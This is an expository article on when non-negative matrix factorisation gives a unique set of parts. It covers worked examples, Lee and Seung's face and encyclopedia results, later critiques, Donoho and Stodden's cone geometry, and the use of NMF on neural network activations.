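# When non-negative matrix factorisation finds a unique set of parts, and what this means for neural network activations

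## What the factorisation is and what a unique answer means

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) describes a table of non-negative numbers using a small set of patterns. It rebuilds each row by adding up these patterns, each multiplied by zero or a positive number, and never subtracts. Chemists use it to separate the spectra of compounds in a mixture, and text researchers use it to find topics in collections of documents. NMF became widely known in 1999, when Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung reported in *Nature* that the patterns it found in photographs of faces looked like noses, eyes and other parts of a face. Paatero and Tapper had published much the same method in 1994 as positive matrix factorisation. According to *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2018), the conjecture that NMF might succeed because it has a unique answer under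 realistic conditions goes back to that 1994 work.

The conjecture matters because two quite different sets of patterns can sometimes rebuild the same table equally well. Anyone who interprets the patterns therefore needs to know whether another set would fit the data as well.

### Parts and weights

Let X be the table, with n rows and p columns. For a collection of images, each row is one image and each column is one pixel, so the entry in row i and column k is the brightness of pixel k in image i. NMF writes X as the product of two smaller tables:

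X = UV, with no negative entry in X, U or V.

V has r rows and p columns. Each row is a pattern of brightness over the pixels, called a part vector, or part for short. U has n rows and r columns and holds the weights, which give the amount of each part in each image. The user chooses r, which is usually much smaller than n and p. The following table shows X, U and V for three images, four pixels and two parts.

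| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Weight of part 1 | Weight of part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Image 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Image 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Part 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | | |
| Part 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | | |

Image 3 contains each part once, so its second pixel has brightness 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2. Image 2 contains part 2 twice and does not contain part 1.

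Principal component analysis, an older method, also writes each row as a weighted sum of patterns, but it allows negative numbers in both the weights and the patterns, so one pattern can cancel another. Patterns can't cancel in NMF, so if a pixel is black (zero) in an image, every part with a positive weight in that image must also be black at that pixel. Most uniqueness results rely on zeros of this kind.

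The factorisation above is exact, meaning that UV equals X in every entry. Measured data can almost never be factorised exactly with a small r. If the fourth pixel of image 3 were 1.3 instead of 1, no two parts would reproduce the table, even if negative numbers were allowed. In such cases, we look for the U and V that make the error in X ≈ UV small. According to Fu and colleagues, the most popular measure of error is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of X and UV. The theory of uniqueness mostly concerns exact factorisations, and the examples below are all exact.

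### Rank and non-negative rank

The rank of X is the smallest r for which X = UV is possible when the entries of U and V may have any sign. The non-negative rank is the smallest r for which this is possible without negative entries. It is at least the rank and at most the smaller of n and p, because every image, or every pixel, can be its own part. The two ranks are equal for tables of rank one or two, but can differ from rank three on. They differ, for example, for a table of four images, each two by two pixels, with the left column lit in the first, the right column in the second, the top row in the third and the bottom row in the fourth.

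| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left column | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Right column | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Top row | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom row | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Adding the left and right pictures gives a fully lit square, and so does adding the top and bottom pictures. The bottom picture therefore equals left plus right minus top, and the table has rank 3. Without subtraction, three parts are too few. A part can only be bright where every picture that uses it is bright, and no two of these pictures share more than one bright pixel. So a part can cover at most two of the table's eight ones, either two pixels in one picture or one pixel in two pictures. Covering all eight takes four parts, so the non-negative rank is 4.

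There are at least two ways to choose those four parts: the four pictures themselves, or the four single pixels. The factorisation is therefore not unique, even though half of the table's entries are zero. *A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (2016) uses this same table, with a row of zeros added, as an example of a table with more than one exact factorisation.

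Most uniqueness results assume that r equals the rank of X. In *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Gillis and Rajkó (2022) consider this the most reasonable assumption for most applications.

### Uniqueness up to order and scale

Strictly speaking, no factorisation with two or more parts is unique. If we swap the two parts in the first table and swap their columns of weights to match, the product is still X. The product is also unchanged if we double part 1 to (4, 2, 0, 0) and halve its weights. Neither change affects the proportions of the entries within each part. The order is just labelling, and the scale is a choice of units that we can fix by convention, for instance by making the entries of each part add up to one.

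The definition of uniqueness therefore ignores both. An exact factorisation X = UV of size r is unique, or identifiable, if every other exact factorisation of size r gives the same part vectors and weights apart from their order and scale. In symbols, any other exact factorisation X = U′V′ of that size must have the form

U′ = UPD and V′ = D⁻¹PᵀV,

where P is a permutation matrix, which reorders the parts, and D is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers, which rescales them.

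The table of three images meets this definition. Suppose two new parts also reproduce X exactly. Because X has rank 2, each new part must be a combination a·(2, 1, 0, 0) + b·(0, 1, 3, 1) of the old parts. Its first pixel is 2a and its third is 3b. Neither may be negative, so a and b are both at least zero. Image 1 contains none of the old part 2. Since nothing cancels, a new part used in image 1 cannot contain any of the old part 2 either, so it must be a multiple of the old part 1. By the same reasoning applied to image 2, the other new part must be a multiple of the old part 2. The parts then determine the weights.

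The argument requires a pixel that is bright only in part 1, a pixel that is bright only in part 2, an image with part 1 but not part 2, and an image with part 2 but not part 1. For r = 2, these requirements are also necessary for a unique answer. Gillis and Rajkó point out that two parts are the only case with a known condition that is both necessary and sufficient.

If we remove image 2, only part 1 is still unique, because image 1 still shows it alone. The other part can now be anything from (0, 1, 3, 1) to (2, 2, 3, 1), which is image 3 itself. Gillis and Rajkó call this partial identifiability, meaning that some parts are the same in every exact factorisation and others are not.

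With three parts, it is harder to tell by looking whether a factorisation is unique. In one of Gillis and Rajkó's examples, the parts are, up to scale, (2, 2, 0, 0), (2, 0, 1, 3) and (0, 2, 3, 1). The four images are the third part alone, the first plus the second, the second alone, and the first plus the third. The factorisation is unique even though no image shows the first part by itself and every pixel is bright in at least two parts.

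### Two exact answers for one table

Uniqueness fails in a table as small as two images of two pixels, (5, 4) and (4, 5).

| Parts | Image 1 | Image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 2·(2, 1) + 1·(1, 2) = (5, 4) | 1·(2, 1) + 2·(1, 2) = (4, 5) |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 5·(1, 0) + 4·(0, 1) = (5, 4) | 4·(1, 0) + 5·(0, 1) = (4, 5) |

Both factorisations are exact and have no negative entries, but reordering or rescaling the parts cannot turn one into the other. Each part in the upper row covers both pixels, while each part in the lower row is a single pixel. There are infinitely many other such factorisations, because the parts (1, d) and (d, 1) reproduce the table for every d from 0 to 0.8. Setting d = 0 gives the single pixels, d = 0.5 gives (2, 1) and (1, 2) at half the size, and d = 0.8 gives the two images, rescaled.

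The parts are not unique here because every number in the table is positive, so the parts can change slightly while both factors stay non-negative. Donoho and Stodden make this point for any number of pixels in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*. If no entry of X is zero and there are as many parts as pixels, the single pixels are one possible set of parts, and adding the same small amount of brightness to every pixel of every part gives another.

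Inserting any invertible r by r matrix Q and its inverse between the factors leaves their product unchanged: UV = (UQ)(Q⁻¹V). If negative entries were allowed, every Q would give a valid pair of factors, and the parts would mean very little. Non-negativity rules out every Q that puts a negative entry in either factor. In the 2 by 2 example, the Q with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) keeps both factors non-negative and turns the upper factorisation into the lower one. When r equals the rank of X, any two exact factorisations of size r are related through some Q. In that case, *Sparse and Unique Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Through Data Preprocessing* (2012) characterises a factorisation as unique when the only matrices Q that keep both factors non-negative are those that reorder and rescale the parts.

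### Unique, correct, and found

Three questions about a factorisation are easy to run together:

- Is it unique?
- Is it correct, meaning that its parts are the ones that generated the data?
- Will an algorithm find it?

Donoho and Stodden complained that nobody had clearly posed the questions of uniqueness and correctness, and wanted an answer that would hold "no matter what algorithm is being employed".

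A unique factorisation of size r is guaranteed to recover the true parts only if some process built X by adding r non-negative parts. Those parts then give an exact factorisation of size r, so if only one exists, it must be theirs. But a factorisation can be unique even when this assumption is false. Suppose that three parts generated the three images of the first table: (2, 1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 3, 0) and a single bright pixel (0, 0, 0, 1). Suppose also that the single pixel always had the same weight as (0, 1, 3, 0), which was 2 in image 2 and 1 in image 3. The resulting X is the same table as before. Its factorisation of size 2 is unique, but it combines two real parts into one because they never occurred separately. Setting r = 3 doesn't fix this, because the true parts then give an exact factorisation, but so do the three images, each taken as its own part.

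Even where a unique exact factorisation exists, an algorithm may not find it. The usual programs start from random factors and improve them step by step, and they can stop at a poor approximation. Finding an exact factorisation also doesn't show that its parts are the right ones. A program may return an exact factorisation of the table with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5) on every run, but this table has many.

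Writers define identifiability differently. Fu and colleagues define it for data generated from true factors, and relative to a criterion such as the smallest squared error. The model is identifiable if the best solution under that criterion equals the true factors up to order and scale. Under this definition, the same data can be identifiable under one criterion and not under another, because a criterion may require more than a good fit.

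They also give an example of why uniqueness matters for interpretation. They list the leading words of five topics that each of two methods found in 1,683 news articles. Latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard statistical model of topics, has no identifiability guarantee that they know of, while AnchorFree has one under mild conditions. The AnchorFree lists match five news stories of the late 1990s, including a strike at General Motors and a basketball final. In the lists from latent Dirichlet allocation, words about the White House scandal of 1998 appear under several topics. The comparison illustrates the problem of mixed topics, but it does not show that the guarantee prevented it, because the two methods also differ in other ways.

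### Activations as the table

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer typically computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, adds a constant, and applies a fixed function to the result. The layer's activations are the outputs of its neurons for a given input. In many networks the fixed function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a layer that ends in a ReLU cannot output a negative number. Recording the outputs of such a layer's p neurons for n images, or for n tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model takes as input), gives an n by p table that NMF can factorise directly. Each part vector is then a pattern over neurons instead of pixels.

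Researchers look for such patterns because a list of activations does not explain how a network arrives at its output. If they could break the activations into recognisable units, say one for wheels and one for fur, they could check which of these the network relies on and notice when it relies on the wrong one. Single neurons often make poor units because many respond to several unrelated things. Part vectors may do better, but if the factorisation is not unique, another set of part vectors reproduces the same activations just as accurately, and that set may have no counterpart to the part somebody labelled "wheels".

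## Lee and Seung's evidence that non-negativity yields parts

The hope that part vectors will match things we can name goes back to the face photographs in Lee and Seung's 1999 paper. They used 2,429 frontal photographs, each 19 by 19 pixels, so X had 2,429 rows and 361 columns. Later papers call this collection the CBCL face set, after the MIT centre it came from.

Lee and Seung used hand-aligned photographs of faces. They rescaled each photograph so that its pixel values had a mean and a standard deviation of 0.25, then replaced values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. Every pixel more than one standard deviation darker than its photograph's average therefore became zero. They mention this step only as preparation, but the zeros it put into X matter for uniqueness.

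Lee and Seung set r to 49. U and V then hold 136,710 numbers between them, compared with 876,869 in X, so the fit can be good only if the parts capture regularities that many faces share. They also ran two older methods, principal component analysis and vector quantisation, on the same photographs with 49 patterns each. Vector quantisation sorts the images into groups and represents each group by one typical image.

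Vector quantisation produced whole faces, and many of the patterns from principal component analysis looked like distorted whole faces. The NMF patterns were small and local, and included several versions of mouths, noses and other features in different positions or shapes. Most of the entries in both NMF factors were zero or nearly zero, and each face combined only some of the parts.

### How each constraint shapes the patterns

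All three methods approximate X by a product UV and differ only in the constraints they place on U and V. Three two-pixel images, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), are enough to show the effect. The first pixel represents the eyes and the second the mouth.

| Method | Constraint | Two patterns for the small example | Patterns for the faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector quantisation | Each image has one weight of 1 and the rest are 0 | (1, 0.5) and (0, 1) | Whole faces |
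| Principal component analysis | Patterns are orthogonal to each other, and so are the columns of weights; any sign is allowed | (1, 1) and (1, −1), up to scale | Distorted whole faces, many with no obvious meaning |
| NMF | No negative entries | (1, 0) and (0, 1), up to scale | Noses, mouths and other local features |

Vector quantisation represents each whole image with a single pattern. The best pattern for a group of images is their average, and the average of whole faces is a blurred whole face. In the example, (1, 0) and (1, 1) share the pattern (1, 0.5), which matches neither. Grouping (0, 1) with (1, 1) instead fits equally well.

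Principal component analysis reproduces all three images exactly, but it builds the first one as half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1). The first pattern adds the mouth and the second removes it. The patterns are orthogonal, meaning that the products of their matching entries add up to zero, so if one pattern is bright everywhere, the others must contain both signs. Lee and Seung blamed these cancellations for the lack of visual meaning in many of the patterns.

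NMF also fits the three images exactly. Because it cannot subtract brightness, it needs a part without a mouth to build the image without a mouth, and a part without eyes to build the image without eyes.

Lee and Seung also tried independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent weights, and it gave whole-face patterns too. They thought independence was the wrong assumption for parts, because parts of a face tend to occur together.

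### The multiplicative updates

To fit U and V, Lee and Seung treated the brightness of each pixel as a random count whose average is the matching entry of UV. Under this model, the best factors are those that maximise

F = Σᵢ Σₖ [Xᵢₖ log(UV)ᵢₖ − (UV)ᵢₖ].

Each term is largest when (UV)ᵢₖ equals Xᵢₖ. The program starts from random positive numbers and alternates between two rules, one for the weights and one for the parts:

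Uᵢₐ ← Uᵢₐ · Σₖ Vₐₖ Xᵢₖ / (UV)ᵢₖ

Vₐₖ ← Vₐₖ · Σᵢ Uᵢₐ Xᵢₖ / (UV)ᵢₖ

After applying the second rule, the algorithm divides each part by the sum of its entries, which fixes the scale. Both rules multiply non-negative numbers together, so no entry can become negative.

Under these rules, the program divides each pixel's brightness among the parts in proportion to what each part currently contributes to that pixel. A part's new weight in an image is the total brightness it receives across that image.

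For example, two images might have two pixels each, with values (8, 0) and (4, 8). If the parts start as (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75) and all four weights start at 4, the reconstruction UV is 4 at every pixel.

| | True brightness | Current contribution of part 1 | Current contribution of part 2 | Share of part 1 | Share of part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1, pixel 1 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
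| Image 1, pixel 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Image 2, pixel 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Image 2, pixel 2 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

Adding up the shares gives new weights of 6 and 2 for image 1, and 5 and 7 for image 2. The reconstructions become (5, 3) and (5.5, 6.5), and F rises from 11.7 to 14.7.

To update the parts, we divide the brightness between them again using the new weights, but add up the shares over images instead of pixels. Part 1 receives 9.93 at the first pixel and 1.54 at the second, so after rescaling it is (0.87, 0.13). Part 2 becomes (0.24, 0.76). Image 1 is black at pixel 2, so an exact fit needs a part that is black there too, and part 1 is now closer to black at that pixel.

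With (1, 0) as one part, any second part from (0, 1) to (1/3, 2/3) reproduces both images exactly. Once UV equals X, every ratio in the update rules is 1, so U and V stop changing. The rules don't favour any of these exact answers over another, so the starting values determine which one the program returns.

In 2000, Lee and Seung, in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, gave a matching pair of rules for the squared error:

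Uᵢₐ ← Uᵢₐ · (XVᵀ)ᵢₐ / (UVVᵀ)ᵢₐ

Vₐₖ ← Vₐₖ · (UᵀX)ₐₖ / (UᵀUV)ₐₖ

These updates are a form of gradient descent, which repeatedly steps in the direction that reduces the error fastest. An ordinary step would subtract η·[(UVVᵀ)ᵢₐ − (XVᵀ)ᵢₐ] from Uᵢₐ, where η is a small step size. If we set η to Uᵢₐ / (UVVᵀ)ᵢₐ, the subtraction becomes the multiplication above.

Lee and Seung proved that these steps never increase the error, even though they are not small and might be expected to overshoot. Holding one factor fixed, they constructed a simpler function that equals the error at the current values of the other factor and is at least as large as the error everywhere else. The update moves to the minimum of this function, where its value is no higher than the current error. The true error at that point is no higher than the function's value, so it cannot exceed the current error.

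They also claimed that repeated updates converge to a local optimum, but this does not follow, because an error that never rises can still level off before reaching one. For example, an entry that is exactly zero stays zero under multiplication even if a larger value would improve the fit. *Algorithms for Internal Validation Clustering Measures in the Post Genomic Era* (2011) cites numerical counter-examples by Gonzalez and Zhang and by Lin, in which the updates fail to approach a local minimum. *Accelerated Multiplicative Updates and Hierarchical ALS Algorithms for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2011) notes that Lin also proposed a slight modification that converges to a stationary point, where the error does not slope downward in any permitted direction.

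### Topics in an encyclopedia

The second data set in the 1999 paper was text. Each entry of X was the number of times one of 15,276 words occurred in one of 30,991 Grolier encyclopedia articles, after Lee and Seung had removed the 430 most common words. They set r = 200. Each part vector is a list of word frequencies, and its most frequent words suggest a topic. One part had "supreme", "court" and "constitutional" near the top, and another had "president", "congress" and "elected". Both parts contributed to the approximation of the article on the Constitution of the United States.

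The word "lead" was prominent in two parts, one with "metal", "copper" and "steel" and the other with "person", "rules" and "law". A method that assigned each word to a single topic could not separate these two meanings. Lee and Seung also argued that vector quantisation would allow only one topic per article, and that principal component analysis would use every topic in every article, some of them negatively. They did not show results from either method on these articles.

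### Addition without subtraction, and the link to neurons

Lee and Seung argued that both results arise because NMF combines components without subtracting any. Pixels in the same part of a face tend to be bright together when that part is present, and NMF can use such groups of pixels as components.

They also drew the method as a two-layer neural network. The upper layer has r hidden units, whose activities are the weights of one image. The lower layer has one unit per pixel, and the entries of V are the strengths of the connections between the layers. Since no connection is negative, an active hidden unit can only make its pixels brighter.

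The two constraints correspond to two facts about biological neurons. Firing rates are never negative, and a synapse, the connection between two neurons, does not switch between exciting and inhibiting. Lee and Seung proposed that these limits may help the brain to develop representations based on parts. Their experiments used only photographs and text, so this remained a conjecture. The proposal also requires adding inhibitory connections to the simple network, to work out the hidden activities from an image.

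In Lee and Seung's network, the non-negative activities are the weights U, which the method has to find. When researchers factorise the activations of a trained network, the non-negative activities are the table X, so the biological argument doesn't directly apply.

### What the experiments left unproved

The 1999 paper showed that NMF found local patterns in one set of aligned faces, where the other methods found whole faces. The paper attributes this difference to non-negativity, but the comparison does not establish that. Vector quantisation also produces factors without negative entries, because its weights are zeros and ones and its patterns are averages of photographs. NMF could therefore have returned any solution that vector quantisation finds, including one made of whole faces. NMF presumably found local patterns because sums of them fit these photographs better, which may not be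 true of other photographs.

Lee and Seung warned that the method might fail on objects seen from very different viewpoints or with many moving joints. They suggested that such cases would probably need models with several layers, and they did not claim that non-negativity alone was enough to find parts.

Lee and Seung also did not prove uniqueness. They dealt with the freedom to rescale the parts, but did not discuss the matrices Q that mix the parts and still leave both factors non-negative. They also could not use the faces to check that the parts were correct, since nobody has a list of the true parts of a photographed face. Donoho and Stodden studied both questions four years later.

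### Faces that do not separate into parts

*The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2014) reproduces the original result, decomposing the CBCL faces into 49 parts, including eyes, noses, moustaches and lips. The same method gives a different kind of result on other photographs.

In *Learning Spatially Localized, Parts-Based Representation*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2001) applied NMF to the ORL face set, which contains ten photographs of each of 40 people, and obtained patterns that covered the whole face. In *Non-negative Matrix Factorization with Sparseness Constraints*, Hoyer (2004) reran NMF and found local patterns for the CBCL faces and global ones for the ORL faces, which confirmed both earlier findings.

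In *Deep Learning of Part-based Representation of Data Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Hosseini-Asl, Zurada and Nasraoui (2016) used the multiplicative updates to find 100 parts from 300 ORL faces, reduced to 46 by 56 pixels. Most of the patterns were again whole faces, although eyes, noses and mouths were visible within them. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues were comparing NMF with their own method, and they judged the patterns by eye.

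Hoyer reports that Li and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to alignment, since the ORL faces are less carefully lined up. This is plausible because a part vector is tied to fixed pixels. If noses appear in ten different places, no single part can represent them all, and a small r doesn't allow ten separate nose parts. But the ORL set also has only 400 photographs, compared with 2,429 in the CBCL set, and its originals are much larger, at 92 by 112 pixels. Shifting the CBCL faces by a few pixels and factorising them again would test the alignment explanation more directly.

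### Hoyer's sparseness constraint

Hoyer's response was to stop relying on non-negativity alone. A vector is sparse if most of its entries are zero or close to zero. In plain NMF, sparseness is a by-product that the user cannot control, so Hoyer turned it into a setting. For a part v with p pixels, he defined

sparseness(v) = (√p − Σ|vₖ| / √(Σvₖ²)) / (√p − 1).

Sparseness is 1 if only one pixel is bright and 0 if all pixels are equally bright. With four pixels, (2, 1, 0, 0) has a sparseness of 0.66 and (0, 1, 3, 1) has 0.49.

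The user chooses a sparseness value for the parts, the weights, or both. To constrain the parts, the algorithm takes a gradient step that reduces the squared error, replaces each part with the nearest non-negative vector that has the required sparseness, and repeats. Constraining the weights works the same way, with sparseness calculated over all the weights of one part across the images.

| Data | Sparseness setting | Result |
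|---|---|---|
| CBCL faces | Parts 0.8 | Local patterns, similar to plain NMF |
| CBCL faces | Parts 0.2 | Patterns that are not local |
| CBCL faces | Weights 0.8 | Whole faces, similar to vector quantisation |
| ORL faces | Parts 0.5, 0.6 or 0.75 | Local patterns, where plain NMF gives whole faces |
| Small patches of natural scenes | Weights 0.85 | Edges and lines, where plain NMF gives round blobs |

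Sparse weights lead to parts that are whole faces because each part can appear strongly in only a few photographs, so it has to account for more of each photograph.

Hoyer's results for the ORL faces depended little on which of the three values he chose. But in the table's CBCL rows, the same photographs yield either local patterns or whole faces, with non-negative factors in every case. When a user sets a high sparseness for the parts and gets small patches, the patches partly reflect that choice, so they are weak evidence that the photographs were made of those patches.

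Local NMF, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2001, raises a similar problem. It also produces local patterns from the ORL faces, but it pushes the parts towards being orthogonal. Two non-negative parts can be orthogonal only if no pixel is nonzero in both, so the method favours separate regions whatever the data contain.

### A test with known parts

We cannot tell from face images which patterns are correct. Spratling (2006), in *Learning Image Components for Object Recognition*, objected that researchers had judged the quality of NMF's parts only subjectively, and used images with known parts instead. In his standard test, each image has 8 by 8 pixels and may contain any of eight horizontal and eight vertical bars, each appearing with probability 1/8. He gave each algorithm 100 or 400 images and counted how many of the 16 bars it recovered, averaged over 25 trials.

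Plain NMF missed many of the bars. Its parts were often random pieces of a bar, and several parts could represent the same bar. This is partly because pixels where two bars cross are no brighter than the rest of the bars, so the image is not the sum of its bars and the true parts do not give an exact factorisation. When Spratling made the brightness add up at crossings, or never mixed horizontal and vertical bars in one image, plain NMF generally found the bars.

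Hoyer's constraint helped with the crossings. With 100 images and room for 32 parts, setting the sparseness of the parts to 0.5 recovered an average of 15.7 of the 16 bars, and constraining the weights as well recovered all 16. But these bars were all the same size, which suits a constraint that gives every part the same sparseness. None of the NMF methods reliably found all the bars in another test, where two of the 16 bars were nine pixels wide, the rest were one pixel wide, and vertical bars were rarer than horizontal ones. Performance also depended heavily on the chosen sparseness, and on some tasks ranged from finding every bar in every trial to finding none.

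Spratling favoured a competing neural network, which did better on the bars but produced whole-face patterns from the CBCL photographs. He also questioned the original face result, writing that some of the local patterns NMF finds in faces roughly match facial features, but others are arbitrary blobs, much like the random pieces of bars.

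## The geometric argument for a single answer

Donoho and Stodden studied whether different sets of parts can fit the same images equally well, which Spratling's bars cannot show. They treated images as points in space and parts as the edges of a cone around those points, so their analysis does not depend on any program.

### Factorising as fitting a cone

An image with p pixels is a point in p-dimensional space, with each pixel's brightness as one coordinate. Since brightness is never negative, every image lies in the non-negative orthant, the region where no coordinate is below zero. This region is a quarter of the plane for two pixels and is shaped like the corner of a room for three.

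The cone of a set of vectors contains all sums of those vectors with non-negative multipliers, and the vectors are its generators. If X = UV with non-negative weights, every image is such a sum of the parts, so it lies in their cone. If the parts also have no negative entries, this cone lies inside the non-negative orthant. Donoho and Stodden therefore restated NMF as the geometric problem of finding a cone with r generators that contains the data and lies inside the orthant.

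Making an image brighter moves it along a line from the origin, so only its direction matters. We can therefore draw the problem on the flat slice where the coordinates add to one. With three pixels, the orthant becomes an equilateral triangle whose corners are the images with only one lit pixel. The other images become points in this triangle, and a cone with three generators becomes a triangle inside it. Finding an exact factorisation of size 3 means finding a triangle that contains all the data images and lies inside the outer triangle. Gillis and Rajkó describe the same task for any r that equals the rank of X, where the shape to find has r corners and lies between an inner shape spanned by the data and an outer one cut from the orthant.

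When r equals the rank, the generators are linearly independent, so they lie along the edges of the cone. The cone therefore determines them up to order and scale, and they determine the weights. The factorisation is then unique exactly when only one such cone fits. *Theorems on Positive Data* (Laurberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2008) traces this criterion to Donoho and Stodden. If r exceeds the rank, two sets of parts can span different spaces, as *A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* shows by example. The results below assume that r equals the rank.

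The table with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5) has many factorisations because its two images span only a narrow wedge in the middle of the quarter-plane. Many wider wedges contain this one and still fit within the quarter-plane.

### Why non-negative weights are not enough

If we require non-negative weights but allow negative entries in the parts, as in semi-NMF, we can always widen a cone that has two or more generators. We replace the generator v₁ with v₁ − t·v₂ for some positive t. The old v₁ equals the new generator plus t·v₂, so the new cone contains v₁ and therefore the whole old cone. But the new generator lies outside the old cone, so the new cone is strictly larger.

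For example, the parts (2, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 3, 1) gave the only NMF of the three images in the opening example. With t = 0.5, the first part becomes (2, 0.5, −1.5, −0.5). The weights remain non-negative:

| Image | Weight of (2, 0.5, −1.5, −0.5) | Weight of (0, 1, 3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| (0, 2, 6, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| (2, 2, 3, 1) | 1 | 1.5 |

Only the negative entries in the new part rule this factorisation out. Abdolali and Gillis (2020) make the same point in *Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* about a related model in which each data point's weights add up to one. Without further constraints, that model never has a unique solution, because any larger shape around the data also works. In NMF, however, the boundary of the orthant can stop the cone from growing.

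### Data without zeros

Even with that boundary, the cone may still be free to shrink, as it is in Donoho and Stodden's example of data without zeros and with as many parts as pixels. Let e_j be the image with a 1 at pixel j and 0 elsewhere. The cone of the single pixels e₁, …, e_p is the whole orthant. The brightened parts that fit the data equally well are

e_j + δ1, for j = 1, …, p,

where 1 is the image with brightness 1 at every pixel and δ is a small positive number. Adding δ1 pulls every generator away from the edge of the orthant towards the middle. The cone becomes slightly narrower, but it still contains the data, because none of the images lay on the boundary.

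For the images (5, 3, 2), (2, 5, 3) and (3, 2, 5), with δ = 0.5, the generators are (1.5, 0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, 1.5).

| Image | Weights for δ = 0 | Weights for δ = 0.5 | Weights for δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 2) | 5, 3, 2 | 3, 1, 0 | 2.5, 0.5, −0.5 |
| (2, 5, 3) | 2, 5, 3 | 0, 3, 1 | −0.5, 2.5, 0.5 |
| (3, 2, 5) | 3, 2, 5 | 1, 0, 3 | 0.5, −0.5, 2.5 |

If the entries of an image x add up to s, its weight on generator k is x_k − δs/(1 + pδ). For these three images, the weights are non-negative for every δ from 0 to 0.5, and each value of δ gives a different exact factorisation. At δ = 0.5, every image has a zero weight, so each one lies on a side of the cone. Increasing δ beyond 0.5 makes the cone too narrow to contain the images.

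Donoho and Stodden claim that any δ below the smallest entry of X works, which is true if we first rescale each image so that its entries add up to one. The smallest entry is then 0.2, and every δ below 0.2 works. Without rescaling, the smallest entry is 2, but δ = 1 fails. This doesn't affect the conclusion, since some positive δ always works.

However, the example has p generators, so it only covers r = p. With fewer parts than pixels, the parts span only a lower-dimensional subspace, and the p generators e_j + δ1 are too many to form an alternative factorisation with r parts. Data with no zeros can then still have a unique factorisation, and Laurberg and colleagues give a 6 by 6 example with three parts. Zeros in U put images on the sides of the cone, and zeros in V put parts on the boundary of the orthant, but neither requires a zero in X.

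### Separable parts and separable weights

Parts are separable if each has a pixel that is bright in that part and black in all the others. Separable parts do not guarantee a unique factorisation. For example, the three-pixel images (5, 3, 2), (2, 5, 3) and (3, 2, 5) can be built from single-pixel parts, which are separable, but they also have infinitely many other factorisations.

Pixels that belong to one part alone rule out any cone that reaches beyond the cone of the parts. Suppose that a combination c₁v₁ + … + c_r v_r of the parts has no negative entry. At the pixel that belongs only to part j, the combination equals c_j times a positive number, so c_j cannot be negative. Every non-negative vector in the span of the parts is therefore in their cone. Since r equals the rank of X, the parts of any other exact factorisation are combinations of the original parts. They are also non-negative,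 so the cone they generate lies inside the original one, as the cones with generators e_j + δ1 do.

Some claims of uniqueness seem to need only separability. An appendix to *Co-clustering of Response and Covariate Variables* (2026) explains how this can be consistent with the example above. Its uniqueness result applies only among separable factorisations, and without this restriction the factorisation is, as usual, not unique. Among the sets e_j + δ1, for instance, only δ = 0 gives separable parts. Anyone who relies on such a result has to know beforehand that the true parts are separable, because a program that only fits the data could return any of the other sets.

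Weights are separable if, for each part, some data point contains only that part. According to Fu and colleagues, researchers who study satellite images used this property well before Donoho and Stodden introduced the word "separability". In satellite images, each data point is one location on the ground and each part is the spectrum of one material. These researchers call a location that shows only one material a pure pixel. With separable weights, every part appears among the data, up to scale, so any cone that contains the data must contain all the parts, and no cone narrower than the one the parts generate can contain the data.

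If both the parts and the weights are separable, the cone can neither grow nor shrink, so the factorisation is unique. Gillis and Rajkó had difficulty tracing the origin of this result. They note that it follows from Donoho and Stodden's work, although Donoho and Stodden do not state it. *Identifiability of Nonnegative Tensor Decompositions via Positive Scattering* (Wang and Yuan, 2026) also includes the result as a special case. It gives a uniqueness criterion for tables with more than two indices, which reduces to exactly these two conditions when applied to an ordinary table.

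Gillis and Rajkó consider the two conditions rather strong and say that most data sets do not satisfy both. For a set of face photographs, separable weights would require a photograph that shows only a nose.

### The ice-cream cone

Donoho and Stodden found that the data can leave the corners of the orthant empty and still allow only one cone. Their example, again with r = p, is a round cone about the diagonal, which they call the ice-cream cone:

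C = {x : x₁ + … + x_p ≥ √(p − 1)·‖x‖}.

Here ‖x‖ is the length of x, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For three pixels, the slice of C is the circle inscribed in the triangle, which touches each side at its midpoint. At the midpoint (1, 1, 0), the sum of the entries and √2·‖x‖ are both 2. The corner (1, 0, 0) is outside C because its sum is 1, which is less than √2·‖x‖, about 1.41. The circle covers about 60% of the triangle.

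Even so, the orthant is the only cone with p generators that contains C and lies inside the orthant. For three pixels, this follows from the known fact that the equilateral triangle has the smallest area of all triangles containing a given circle. The outer triangle is equilateral and fits tightly around the circle. Any other triangle inside it would have a smaller area, so it could not contain the circle.

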